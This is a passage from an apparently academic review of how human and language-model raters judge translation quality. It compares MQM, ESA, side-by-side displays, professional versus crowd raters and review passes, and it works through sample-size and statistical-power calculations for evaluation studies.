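Best-worst scaling also made two changes at once: it introduced a forced choice and put all the translations on one screen. Showing them together may have helped in an unintended way, because GPT-4o, DeepL and Google Translate shared much of their wording, while the human translations had the most distinctive vocabulary overall. A student who saw several similar versions and one very different one may have guessed that the different one was human, or just found it fresher. A set with two good human translations and one machine translation would help to check this, since the machine translation would then be the odd one out.

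The professionals' results are easier to interpret because the same people marked errors and gave SQM scores. For English to German, the human translation ranked first in 83 percent of cases by their scores but in only 33 percent by their marks. They evidently valued something that their marks did not capture, even though they could mark good solutions as well as errors. But the formula applied to the marks gave a brilliant phrase the same weight as a misplaced comma, so a better formula might have narrowed the gap.

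The study is small. The percentages for students are consistent with samples of about 15 to 24 paragraphs per language pair, and a single student supplied the main ratings for each pair. The study gives good reason to distrust student MQM for comparing excellent literary translations, but no experienced MQM raters took part, so it does not show how they would have done.

### Asking about one quality at a time

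When raters choose the better of two translations overall, their choice reflects more than errors, but it doesn't show which qualities decided it. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models revise their own translations of literary texts. Raters preferred the revised version for fluency in 98 percent of comparisons, but their preferences for adequacy were much more mixed. Someone who asked only which version was better might conclude that revision had made the translations more faithful.

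Asking about each aspect of a translation separately may also help raters agree. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three people compare pairs of machine translations into Chinese for faithfulness, fluency, consistency of style and overall quality, with ties allowed. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.81, which is very high for this kind of task. Gao and colleagues attribute the agreement to the explicit criteria and to how simple it is to compare two translations.

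Their own figures give little support to the first explanation. For translations from English, kappa was 0.66 for faithfulness, fluency and overall quality, so raters agreed as much on the general question as on the specific ones. In the 2018 experiment, professionals also made paired choices with a specific question, but kappa was only 0.13 to 0.32. A more likely explanation is that many of Gao and colleagues' pairs were easier to judge and that their raters had practised together in several pilot rounds. The pairs included translations from a small, clearly weaker system, though it appeared in fewer pairs than the other systems.

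The same rater can both mark errors and choose between translations. In *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*, Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) had translators mark the errors in two machine translations of a paragraph, choose the better one and explain the choice in their own words. They did this for 720 pairs in 18 language combinations. If it were already known which translation was better, this design could show whether raters who choose it do so because of errors or because of something they had no way to mark.

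### Two translations side by side

In ordinary MQM, a rater sees one translation at a time. If two translations contain the same clumsy phrase, the rater may mark it in one and overlook it in the other, which creates a false difference between them. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) found that when raters marked an error in wording that two translations shared, they usually failed to mark it in the other translation.

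Song and colleagues compared three methods on news texts from WMT 2023:

- ordinary MQM
- MQM with two translations side by side
- a side-by-side choice on a five-point scale from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, with no marking of errors

The same three professional translators judged each translation by all three methods. There were five pairs of translations for Chinese to English and five for English to German, all chosen because an automatic metric rated them as similar in quality.

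Putting translations side by side made raters far more consistent. For Chinese to English, when two translations shared an error, raters marked it in both 68 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. For English to German, the figure rose from 45 to 79 percent. Raters also became more consistent across translations they had not seen together, perhaps because comparing translations gave them a clearer idea of what counts as an error. They also agreed with each other more, and ties became more common.

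One of the English–German pairs compared the human reference with GPT-4. This was the reference that WMT's MQM raters had ranked first in 2023, so there is some reason to think it was better. Lower scores are better in all three rows, but the units differ between MQM and the choice:

| Method | Human | GPT-4 | p | Agreement (alpha), all five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, one at a time | −0.35 | −0.27 | 0.037 | 0.23 |
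| MQM, side by side | −0.32 | −0.31 | 0.412 | 0.36 |
| Choice, side by side | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.027 | 0.24 |

All three methods put the human translation first, but the one with the highest rater agreement barely separated it from the machine translation. A researcher who chose a protocol by agreement alone would have picked the one that largely missed the assumed difference in quality.

This is a single pair with 104 segments, and the gap between the first two results is only about equal to its standard error. The ordinary MQM ratings also date from 2023, and the others from 2024. So it would be rash to conclude that side-by-side MQM is less sensitive.

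The simple choice showed a significant difference in eight of the ten pairs, and each version of MQM did so in six. The choice also costs about a third less than ordinary MQM. Its higher number of significant differences fits poorly with Song and colleagues' conclusion that the choice is less able to capture subtle differences. They base that conclusion on the high number of ties and on one English–German pair, where the choice put two systems in the opposite order from both versions of MQM, but that reversal was not significant. However, the true order of most of the pairs is unknown, so some of the extra significant results may reflect raters' tastes rather than quality.

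In side-by-side comparisons of Chinese texts, agreement was also clearly higher for the shortest third of segments (about 13 words on average) than for the longest third (about 53). A rater who compares two long passages has to weigh an error in one place against an error in another. The WMT organisers had hoped to avoid this difficulty in 2007 by ranking parts of sentences.

### Three or more on one screen

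Contrastive ESA extends the idea to more than two translations. Zouhar and colleagues tested it on English texts from WMT 2025 with ten Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a professional. The texts had 97 segments in 38 documents, including news, narrated videos and screenshots of social media posts.

Professional translators saw one, two, three or four translations per screen. Each rater eventually saw every translation of a given document, but always with the same number on screen. Two sets of raters did the whole task, and some translations appeared twice so that the researchers could check whether raters repeated their own scores. The disagreement figures below are average differences on the 100-point scale:

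| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement with own earlier score | Errors marked per segment | Rank of human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 5th |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | joint 4th |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 3rd |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 3rd |

Raters worked 31 percent faster and disagreed less with each other when they saw three translations on screen instead of one. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three. They see the results as evidence of better ratings, because raters read the source only once for several translations and can apply the same standard to all of them.

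Showing three translations per screen instead of one reduced disagreement between raters by 15 percent, but it also reduced the differences between the translations' scores. The ten average scores ran from 58.0 to 80.4 with one translation per screen and from 64.5 to 83.2 with three, and their standard deviation fell by about 16 percent, from 6.7 to 5.7. Relative to the noise, the translations were about as far apart as before, so on this rough calculation a single rating was no better for telling them apart. The gain was in speed, since the time saved would allow about 45 percent more ratings.

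A smaller experiment with four translations suggests that the wording of the scale matters nearly as much as the display. Zouhar and colleagues showed raters one translation at a time and compared ordinary ESA with their new version, which has steps of five points, fuller descriptions of the scores and a more detailed tutorial. Disagreement fell from 15.9 points with ordinary ESA to 13.4 with the new version. Raters also took slightly longer and marked more errors, 3.5 per segment instead of 2.8, so the closer agreement did not come from less careful reading.

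By contrast, raters marked fewer errors and gave higher scores when more translations appeared on the screen together. They may have stopped marking harmless phrases once they saw that other translators had made the same choice, or they may have skimmed. Riley and colleagues found that raters miss many errors on a first reading, so a lower count could easily mean more missed errors. Song and colleagues found no general drop in marks when they put two translations side by side. The average rater marked somewhat fewer errors for Chinese to English and slightly more for English to German. Since a joint display doesn't always lead to fewer marks, workload is a plausible cause of the drop here.

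The higher rank of the human translation is just as hard to interpret. When raters saw one translation per screen, the human translation scored 1.0 point below the system Command-A and 0.6 below Claude 4. When they saw three, it scored 3.2 points above Command-A and 2.4 above Claude 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Algharb scored higher than the human translation in both cases. Perhaps raters could better appreciate a natural phrase when they saw less natural versions next to it. That would be better discrimination if naturalness is part of what the researchers want to measure, but it would also mean that raters were now judging something other than the presence of errors.

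Chance is another possible explanation. Raters differed by 17 to 20 points on the same translation, and there were only 97 segments, so a shift of three or four points between two averages is not very surprising. The trend is also uneven, since the human translation's lead over the average machine fell from 2.9 points to 1.7 with two translations per screen, then rose to 4.9 with three and 4.8 with four.

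Zouhar and colleagues checked whether the arrangement of the screen distorted the scores:

- Position. Scores hardly depended on whether a translation came first or last on the screen.
- Similar neighbours. A translation might lose points beside similar ones, because raters already know which errors to look for. The average effect was −0.2 points, and its direction varied.
- Strong neighbours. A translation scored about half a point lower when the others on the screen were better. The effect was small, but it pointed the same way in every test, and the largest estimate was −1.4 points.

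These effects seem too small to explain the human translation's rise, and they can't explain why the scores moved closer together. If strong neighbours lower a translation's score, the weakest systems' scores should fall most, because nearly all their neighbours are stronger, and the gaps between systems should widen. Instead, two translations of the same text differed by an average of 12.9 points when they shared a three-translation screen, compared with 17.8 on separate screens. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to greater consistency, but raters might equally have hesitated to give very different scores to translations they could see were alike.

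The neighbour tests only compare screens that each show several translations, so they can't show what changes when a translation appears with others instead of alone. The human translation's placement doesn't resolve this either, because its true rank is unknown. WMT's official English–Japanese ratings put it in the top cluster, which fits third place slightly better than fifth, but those ratings also came from ESA.

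Researchers could distinguish between the explanations with a test in which they already know which translation is better. They could add a good translation and a copy of it with one realistic error, then compare how reliably raters score the copy lower when each screen shows one translation and when it shows three. The two versions would have to appear on different screens, because raters who saw them side by side could find the error from the few words that differ, without reading the source.

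## Choosing raters and giving them time

Microsoft followed normal practice when it hired crowd workers in 2018, and evidence supported that practice. Läubli and colleagues cite experiments with systems from WMT 2012, in which crowd workers scored translations between Spanish and English. The workers needed only one language, because they compared each translation with a reference. To find careless workers, the researchers removed phrases from some translations and discarded the ratings of anyone who did not reliably score these versions lower. The remaining ratings confirmed WMT's ranking of the systems and showed more significant differences than the original judgments, at a cost of about $40 per system. Raising the pay to a dollar or more for 100 ratings attracted more workers whose ratings the researchers could not use.

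Läubli and colleagues doubt that such findings carry over to newer systems. Machine translations in 2012 were much worse, and the people whose judgments the crowd matched were usually machine translation developers, not translators. An attentive reader can spot a missing phrase or scrambled grammar without training. A neural system is more likely to produce a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning, and a rater who passes the missing-phrase check may still miss that kind of error. Läubli and colleagues also cite a comparison across 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did and corrected very little when given the chance.

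### Translators and researchers on the same sentences

Toral and colleagues could test the difference directly, because their five raters included both professional translators and researchers. These are the two groups' TrueSkill scores for texts originally written in Chinese:

| Translation | Two translators | Three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human translation | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Combo-6 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
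| Google Translate | −3.46 | −2.27 |

The human translation scored 1.05 points higher than Combo-6 among the translators and 0.38 points higher among the researchers. Only the translators' preference was significant. Läubli and colleagues reported the same ratings again in 2020, so the two papers report a single experiment.

TrueSkill produces smaller gaps when raters are less consistent, so we would expect all the gaps to be smaller among the researchers than among the translators. Combo-6's lead over Google Translate was 31 percent smaller, but the human translation's lead over Combo-6 was 63 percent smaller. The researchers still saw the obvious difference between the two machine systems but missed most of the subtler difference between Combo-6 and the human translation. Carelessness alone would probably have shrunk both gaps by similar proportions.

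But the groups also differed in first language, which could account for part of the result, as in the 2018 experiment. All three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the two translators was a native speaker of English. The groups were also small, and one researcher rated only 18 of the 49 articles. If Toral and colleagues' published confidence figures are the widths of 95 percent intervals, the difference between the two leads is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

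The translators also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25, compared with 0.06 to 0.20 for the three possible pairs of researchers. However, this comparison includes only one pair of translators, and the professionals in the 2018 experiment reached only 0.13 or 0.14 in most conditions. The literary ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues provide stronger support, since professionals put the human translation first far more often than students did.

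### Crowd workers and professionals on the same scale

Freitag and colleagues separated the effect of the rater from that of the scale in a much larger experiment. They took ten translations each of the English–German and Chinese–English news texts from WMT 2020 and collected three new sets of ratings:

- crowd workers using SQM, with one rating per segment
- six professional translators using SQM, with three ratings per segment
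- six other professionals using MQM, also with three ratings per segment

All of these raters were native speakers of the target language and could read the rest of the document. The two sets of SQM ratings differ mainly in who the raters were, and the main difference between the two sets of professional ratings is the scale. All of these ratings can also be compared with WMT's own ratings of the same translations.

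English–German had three human translations. Human-A and Human-B were ordinary references. For Human-P, linguists had reworded an existing reference as much as possible, using synonyms and different sentence structures. The table shows each score with its rank. Lower is better for MQM only:

| Languages | Translation | WMT (z-score) | Crowd, SQM | Professionals, SQM | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
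| English–German | Human-B | 0.569 (1st) | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) | 0.75 (1st) |
| English–German | Human-A | 0.446 (4th) | 5.20 (2nd) | 4.90 (2nd) | 0.91 (2nd) |
| English–German | Human-P | 0.299 (10th) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
| English–German | Best machine | 0.495 (2nd) | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 2.02 (4th) |
| Chinese–English | Human-A | not rated | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
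| Chinese–English | Human-B | −0.029 (9th of 9) | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| Chinese–English | Best machine | 0.102 (1st) | 5.11 (1st) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |

Both groups of professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. Crowd workers rated only the two ordinary German references above every machine translation, and by a much smaller margin. One of these references, Human-B, led the best machine translation by 1.21 points in the professionals' ratings and by 0.20 in the crowd's, both on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the crowd rated a machine translation above both human ones.

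Crowd workers supplied a third as many ratings, but this does not explain why their averages were so close together, because having fewer ratings makes an average less stable without pulling it towards the others. The crowd workers evidently distinguished less between better and worse translations. They did recognise the weakest one, which came last in both language pairs whether crowd workers or professionals rated it.

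Human-P may have ranked low for a different reason. Freitag and colleagues argue that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the source, and so undervalue free ones. The crowd ratings alone are weak evidence for this, since Human-P was only 0.07 points behind the best machine. WMT's raters put Human-P last, but for English–German they were a mix of researchers and translators, so if a preference for literal translation was responsible, crowd workers were not the only raters who had it.

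WMT's ratings differ from the others in too many ways to isolate the effect of the rater. WMT had fewer than one usable rating per segment and did not rate the same documents for every system. For Chinese to English, its crowd workers also judged against a reference instead of the source. That may have contributed to Human-B's last place, because raters who treat one human translation as the standard can easily mark another down for being different.

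The scale seems to have mattered less than the rater. Freitag and colleagues write that the gap between human and machine is larger in the MQM ratings, but SQM and MQM have different units. A rough way around this is to divide Human-A's lead over the best machine by the range of scores among the machines:

| Languages | Crowd, SQM | Professionals, SQM | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
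| Chinese–English | −0.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Replacing crowd workers with professionals increased the relative lead a great deal, while replacing SQM with MQM reduced it slightly. These figures are crude, especially for the crowd, because much of the range among its machine scores may be due to chance. But they are no evidence that MQM made professionals better at telling human from machine translation. The two scales also produced mostly the same system ranking, although they often disagreed about individual segments.

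Professional translators may recognise human writing and reward it, but they did not always favour it. The MQM raters penalised the human translations more than the machine translations for added content in both language pairs, and for omissions in Chinese to English. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply the same method to news texts from 2021. For English to German, the human translation had an error score of 0.39 and a standard machine translation had 2.03. For German to English, the raters scored the machine translation better, with 0.35 against 0.45 for the human translation.

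Professionals also differ in how strict they are. Among the six Chinese–English MQM raters, the most lenient gave an average penalty of 3.50 per segment and the strictest gave 6.27. This difference did no obvious harm to the ranking, because each rater judged all ten translations of every document they worked on. If the strictest rater had judged only human translations and the most lenient only machine translations, the humans' lead would have disappeared.

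### What slower raters find

Professional raters still need enough time to read carefully. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026, first published in 2025), Popov, Negodin and colleagues argue that WMT's raters spend too little time. They collected new ratings of a human reference and seven machine translations from WMT 2024, all from English into Russian.

Thirteen professional translators used RATE, a protocol that Popov and colleagues designed. It has fewer error categories than MQM but grades severity from 1 to 5, and raters finish with separate scores from 0 to 100 for accuracy and fluency. Another group used ESA. They were native speakers of Russian with advanced English, but they did not need a degree or experience in translation. WMT's existing ESA ratings completed the comparison:

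| | WMT's raters, ESA | The study's raters, ESA | Professional translators, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Rank of human translation by score | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| Rank of human translation by marked errors | 1st | 4th | 3rd |

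The biggest change came between the two ESA groups, who used nearly the same protocol. The study's own raters took more than four times as long as the other group and marked five times as many errors. The professional translators took more than twice as long as the study's raters but found hardly any additional major errors. Most of what they added was minor, and they graded some of it as debatable.

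The slower raters also separated the better translations more clearly. With the weakest system excluded, the average scores of the other seven translations spanned 4.9 points in WMT's ratings, 8.0 in the study's ESA ratings and 9.6 in the translators' ratings. More of the differences between systems were also significant. Careful reading should have these effects, although stronger personal preferences can also widen the range.

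Greater care had a mixed effect on how the human translation was rated. The professional translators ranked it first for fluency, with 87.1 against 84.1 for Dubformer's system, but third for accuracy, with 80.8, behind Dubformer (83.7) and Claude 3.5 (82.4). The two scores average 83.94 for the human translation and 83.87 for Dubformer, so first place depends on how much each quality counts. Dubformer would win if accuracy had a weight of 52 percent instead of 50. WMT's quick raters had marked the fewest errors in the human translation, while slower raters found more faults in it.

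Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of rater may matter more than the protocol. Their study makes this plausible, but the comparison is confounded because the translators had different training from the ESA raters, used a different protocol and took longer. The comparison between the two ESA groups is also confounded, because the study's raters had extra examples of major and minor errors and saw all eight translations of a segment together, while standard ESA shows one. The 34 seconds is a published ESA figure that matches Kocmi and colleagues' English–German experiment, whereas Popov and colleagues timed their own raters on the Russian texts.

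All of these results concern one language pair, and most of the research team worked for Yandex, which had a system in the test. The translators ranked that system only third for fluency and sixth for accuracy. However, the team criticises existing protocols for giving fluency too little weight, and giving it more would help a system that ranks higher for fluency than for accuracy.

Popov and colleagues also report that the professional translators found 90 percent of the errors WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters found only 21 percent of the errors the translators had marked. The 90 percent is probably too high, because the calculation counted the translators as having found 100 percent of the errors in any segment where WMT's raters had marked none. There must have been many such segments, since WMT's raters marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment.

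A later study by some of the same researchers comes closer to isolating the rater. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had both professional linguists and assessors without translation training use RATE on 600 English–Russian translations. Both groups could compare two translations of each source segment. Here they serve as judges of each other's work, with two linguists providing the standard and a third showing how well professionals agree:

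| Raters | Errors found | Major errors found | Marks that matched the standard | Same order for the two translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist, RATE | 47% | 65% | 44% | 75% |
| Assessors, RATE | 39% | 56% | 47% | 68% |
| WMT's raters, ESA | 12% | 27% | 62% | 43% |

Under the same protocol, the linguists agreed with the standard ordering more often than the assessors did, by a modest 7 points over 300 pairs. That difference is about twice the standard error if the two results are independent. Some of it may arise because the linguists share professional habits that lead them to agree with each other, rather than because they have better judgment.

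WMT's raters did much worse, at 43 percent. That is below the 50 percent expected from guessing, presumably because they often marked no errors in either translation and a tie did not count as correct. The errors they did mark were more likely to match the standard than those marked by the other groups. They seem to have noticed some real errors but missed most of the others.

Even with the same protocol, comparing linguists with assessors doesn't separate skill from time, because linguists spent about 21 minutes per translated segment and assessors about 10. These averages are based on total hours worked, and are better for planning than median times, which can hide a few very slow segments. Ten thousand rated segments would cost about $48,900 with linguists and $6,500 with assessors, so one linguist judgment costs as much as seven or eight assessor judgments. The additional judgments may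 be worth more if the assessors' errors are random, but they won't help if the assessors share a preference for literal translation.

### A second look at the same translation

To find out what extra time does, one has to keep the rater the same. Riley and colleagues did this when they had professionals review their own MQM marks. They also had raters review marks by a colleague or an automatic system, without telling them where the marks came from:

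| Source of the first marks | Language pair | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater | Chinese–English | 11% | 30% |
| Same rater | English–German | 10% | 41% |
| Another rater | Chinese–English | 25% | 59% |
| Another rater | English–German | 21% | 55% |

The percentages are relative to the number of errors marked before the review. Suppose a rater first marked 100 errors in the English–German texts. After the review, about 90 of these remained and 41 were new, for a total of 131, so the first pass missed 31 percent of the final errors. The same calculation gives 25 percent for Chinese to English. If a third pass would find more errors, the first pass missed a larger share.

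These were experienced raters who regularly did this kind of work, so a single pass by anyone is unlikely to find every error. If raters miss the same share of errors in every translation, the gaps between average error counts shrink but the ranking stays the same. But if errors are easier to miss in smooth prose, a hurried reading would help the most fluent translation most, which could change the ranking.

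Riley and colleagues judged the second pass by whether it made separate groups of raters agree more. For each source segment, they checked how often two sets of marks ranked a pair of translations the same way, counting shared ties as agreement. For English to German, two raters' first passes agreed about 57 percent of the time. Agreement rose to between 65 and 66 percent when one set of marks came from raters reviewing their own work and the other from raters reviewing a colleague's. For Chinese to English, it rose from about 53 to 57 percent.

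Some of this improvement occurs because a review of a colleague's work combines two raters' judgments, and pooled judgments usually agree better than individual ones even if nobody reads more carefully. The effect of a second look is better estimated from comparisons in which one side reviewed their own marks and the other did a single pass. In those comparisons, agreement rose by about 1 point for Chinese to English and by 2 to 4 points for English to German. Agreement is also not the same as sensitivity, as the side-by-side MQM ratings of the human reference and GPT-4 showed.

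When reviewing, raters may accept whatever is already on the screen. To test this, Riley and colleagues marked random words as major errors in one document per language pair, avoiding any words that the original raters had marked. Reviewers left 13 percent of these false marks untouched for Chinese to English and 25 percent for English to German. A few people were mostly responsible, including one who left 79 percent. False marks like these could help an evaluator find raters who need more training or should not review other people's work.

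### Language models as raters

A language model can read the source and translation, mark errors and give a score at a fraction of the cost of a human rater. Researchers usually test such a model by comparing how closely it agrees with human raters to how closely they agree with each other. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) made this comparison for MQM and ESA in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, using WMT ratings and their own ratings of long web texts in 70 language pairs.

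Almaghout and colleagues found weak agreement among humans and between humans and models. Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, for nearly all language pairs and text types. For scores in WMT's ESA ratings, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly worse in 20. They warn against treating the 8 as proof that the model can replace people, because an unreliable human standard is easy to match.

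The models had particular trouble with minor errors, which matter most when translations are close in quality. In the WMT 2023 ratings, the overlap score for minor errors was 0.33 between human raters and 0.12 to 0.17 between the four models and human raters, where 1 would mean complete overlap. For major errors, the scores were 0.45 between human raters and 0.31 to 0.43 between the models and human raters.

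Human agreement was very high only for Egyptian Arabic, with alpha above 0.90. About 60 percent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and raters had instructions to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of zero. People did this consistently, but the models, which had the same instructions, gave these otherwise accurate translations high scores. The human agreement came largely from this easily applied rule, so it is weak evidence of how well those raters could distinguish competent Egyptian translations.

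*Beyond Prompts* is much more favourable to language models. Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a short version of the RATE instructions and two sets of examples, then had Claude merge their reports. The merged report contained 60 percent of the errors in the linguists' standard, compared with 47 percent for the third linguist, and its marks were about as likely to be correct. It matched the linguist in ordering translations by accuracy or fluency, but scored lower in ordering them by weighted errors, at 69 percent against 75. It cost $1,720 for 10,000 segments instead of about $48,900.

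*Beyond Prompts* found examples helpful, but Almaghout and colleagues did not. Differences in the models and examples probably explain much of this contrast. Almaghout and colleagues used different and mostly less capable models, and several linguists had discussed and agreed on the examples in *Beyond Prompts*. When the *Beyond Prompts* team instead used examples from WMT's ratings, error detection became slightly worse than with no examples, perhaps because a model that learns from hurried ratings can miss the kinds of errors that the raters missed.

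Models can also mark errors for a human to review. When the professionals in Riley and colleagues' study started from automatic marks, they added marks for about twice as many errors as the system had found, so they were not just approving its list. Their final marks agreed better with reviewed human marks than ratings from scratch did, and they worked 2 to 12 percent faster. But some reviewers accepted false marks, which is a reason for caution because a model's mistakes may follow a pattern and affect some translations more than others.

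A model that agrees well with people overall can still score human translations unfairly. The judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and ranked the machine translations in a believable order, with strong commercial systems near the top and small open models at the bottom. But it ranked post-edited human translations far above those written from scratch, while the campaign's human raters ranked the ones from scratch first. Differences between language pairs do not explain this preference, because Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese each had both kinds of human translation, and in both pairs the post-edited one came first and the one from scratch came 15th.

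If the judge favoured text that stayed close to the source, it had the same weakness that Freitag and colleagues suspected in crowd workers. Another possible cause is that, for the speech texts, FACET had only a transcript to compare the translations with, so a translator who heard the speaker correctly could lose points for departing from a faulty transcript. Someone who tested this judge only on machine translations would have found little wrong with it.

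## How many ratings the test needs

A study with too few ratings can miss a difference that its protocol could reveal with more, regardless of who the raters are. Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power at a significance threshold of 5 percent, which means accepting a 20 percent chance of missing a difference of that size.

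### Choosing between two translations

The sign test counts how many untied ratings each translation wins. Its power depends on p, the share that the better translation would win over an unlimited number of ratings. For 80 percent power in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, a study needs about this many untied ratings:

n = ((0.98 + 0.84·√(p(1−p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 0.98 is 1.96 × 0.5. If raters have no preference, the share in a sample of n ratings has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and a share is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50 percent. If the true share were exactly at that threshold, a study would find a significant difference only half the time. The term with 0.84 adds the margin needed to raise this to 80 percent.

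| True share of untied wins | Untied ratings for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Halving the distance between the preference rate and 50 percent roughly quadruples the number of untied ratings the test needs. Ties raise the total further. In the 2018 experiment, raters called ties in 28.5 percent of the document ratings for fluency, and at that rate it takes 273 ratings to get 195 untied ones.

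In 2018, raters judging the adequacy of documents preferred the human translation in 104 of 178 untied ratings, or 58.4 percent. If that was the true share, a study would need about 275 untied ratings for 80 percent power. With 178, it would have about a 60 percent chance of a significant result. The 2018 result was significant by a narrow margin, since the threshold was 103 ratings in favor of the human translation.

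Läubli and colleagues say they found significant results with a modest sample because the effects were large, but significant results from small samples also tend to overstate effects. If raters truly preferred the human translation in 55 percent of untied ratings, only about a quarter of studies with 178 such ratings would find it significantly better. All of those studies would report a share of at least 57.9 percent. Anyone who uses such a share to choose the sample size for a follow-up will probably collect too few ratings.

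Comparing two protocols takes more ratings than testing one. Suppose raters prefer the better translation 60 percent of the time under one protocol and 50 percent under another. Showing that the first share is above 50 percent takes 195 untied ratings, but showing that the two shares differ takes about 390 under each protocol. If the shares are 60 and 55 percent, showing a difference takes about 1,530 under each. The 2018 experiment had 178 and 189 untied adequacy ratings under its two protocols.

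### Ratings that are not independent

These numbers apply only if each rating is independent of the others. In practice, several raters judge the same text, and each rater judges many texts. If one translation of an article contains an obvious blunder, all four raters will probably prefer the other translation, so their four votes provide little more information than one.

The design effect measures how much information this costs:

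design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings in each group, such as the ratings of one article, and ρ is how similar ratings in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than ratings from different groups) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ratings. With four ratings for each of 50 articles and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so the 200 ratings are equivalent to 125 independent ones. A design effect of 1.6 would also lower the power of the 2018 document ratings from 60 percent to a little over 40 percent.

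Ratings are also grouped by rater, and these groups are larger. If four raters each judge 50 articles, a ρ of only 0.02 gives a design effect of 1.98, so the 200 ratings are worth about 100 independent ones. In a direct comparison, a rater's strictness cancels out because it applies to both translations, but a preference for literal translation can still favor one of them.

Microsoft's parity study also relied on ratings that were not all independent. Graham, Haddow and Koehn point out in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2020), the published version of their 2019 paper, that the 828 ratings for each translation of the Chinese originals covered only 92 sentences, each rated nine times. They recommend using the number of distinct translations as the sample size.

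That is a cautious rule, since nine ratings of a sentence provide more information than one. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from the translations and how much from noise in the ratings. In WMT's crowd ratings from 2021, the translations accounted for 23 percent. With a ρ of 0.23, Microsoft's 828 ratings would be worth about 290 independent ones, rather than 92. This estimate depends on the data, since the translations accounted for 10 percent of the variation in one set of professional SQM ratings and 53 percent in another.

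Once researchers have the ratings, they no longer need to guess ρ. A mixed model estimates the average preference and how far each text and rater departs from it, and it widens the confidence interval to match. A simpler method is to resample by document. With 50 articles, researchers draw 50 at random with replacement, keep all the ratings of each article drawn, and recalculate the share. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the shares form a confidence interval. This interval accounts for variation among texts but not among raters, so it applies only to the four raters who took part. A mixed model can't estimate well how much raters differ from only four of them either.

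Ignoring which rater gave each rating makes results look more reliable than they are. In simulations for *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), p-values rose when the model accounted for each rater's behaviour across items. The best number of raters also rose, from 40 to 100 in one data set and from 9 to 20 in another. Those data sets concern safety and toxicity, where people may disagree more than they do about translations, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to translation.

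### The power of the parity tests

Graham and colleagues calculated the power of the rank-sum test that WMT uses. Their effect size is the probability that a translation from one source scores lower than one from the other, so 0.5 means no difference:

| Effect size | 55 items | 385 items | About 1,500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 8% | 30% | 81% |
| 0.44 | 19% | 82% | over 99% |
| 0.42 | 30% | 97% | over 99% |

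On the Chinese originals, the effect size for Microsoft's professional translation against Combo-5, its closest rival, was 0.435. The fuller table in the 2019 version by Graham and colleagues gives a power of 34 percent for an effect size of 0.44 with 110 sentences, and Microsoft had 92. So if the sample size is the number of sentences, a tie on these texts was likely even if the human translation was better.

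A general target of 385 sentences is probably too low. The effect size of 0.435 compares averages of nine ratings per sentence, which are much less noisy than single ratings. With only one or two ratings per sentence, the measured effect would be smaller and the study would need more sentences. Graham and colleagues had about 900 sentences with two ratings each when they repeated the evaluation, which gave them some margin. They also had to collect twice as many ratings as they could use, because only 6,606 of 13,214 came from workers who passed the quality checks.

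Graham and colleagues use the power figure of 8 percent to criticise the 2018 experiment for having only 55 documents, but that figure applies to a much smaller difference than the raters reported. For the share they did report, the table gives power of between 30 and 37 percent, which is still poor. However, low power mainly undermines findings of a tie, and Läubli and colleagues found a significant difference for documents. The concerns there are that the result may exaggerate the difference and that the ratings may not be independent.

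### Average scores

When raters give scores, the number of ratings depends on the difference between the averages, δ, and the standard deviation of single ratings, σ. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, each translation needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

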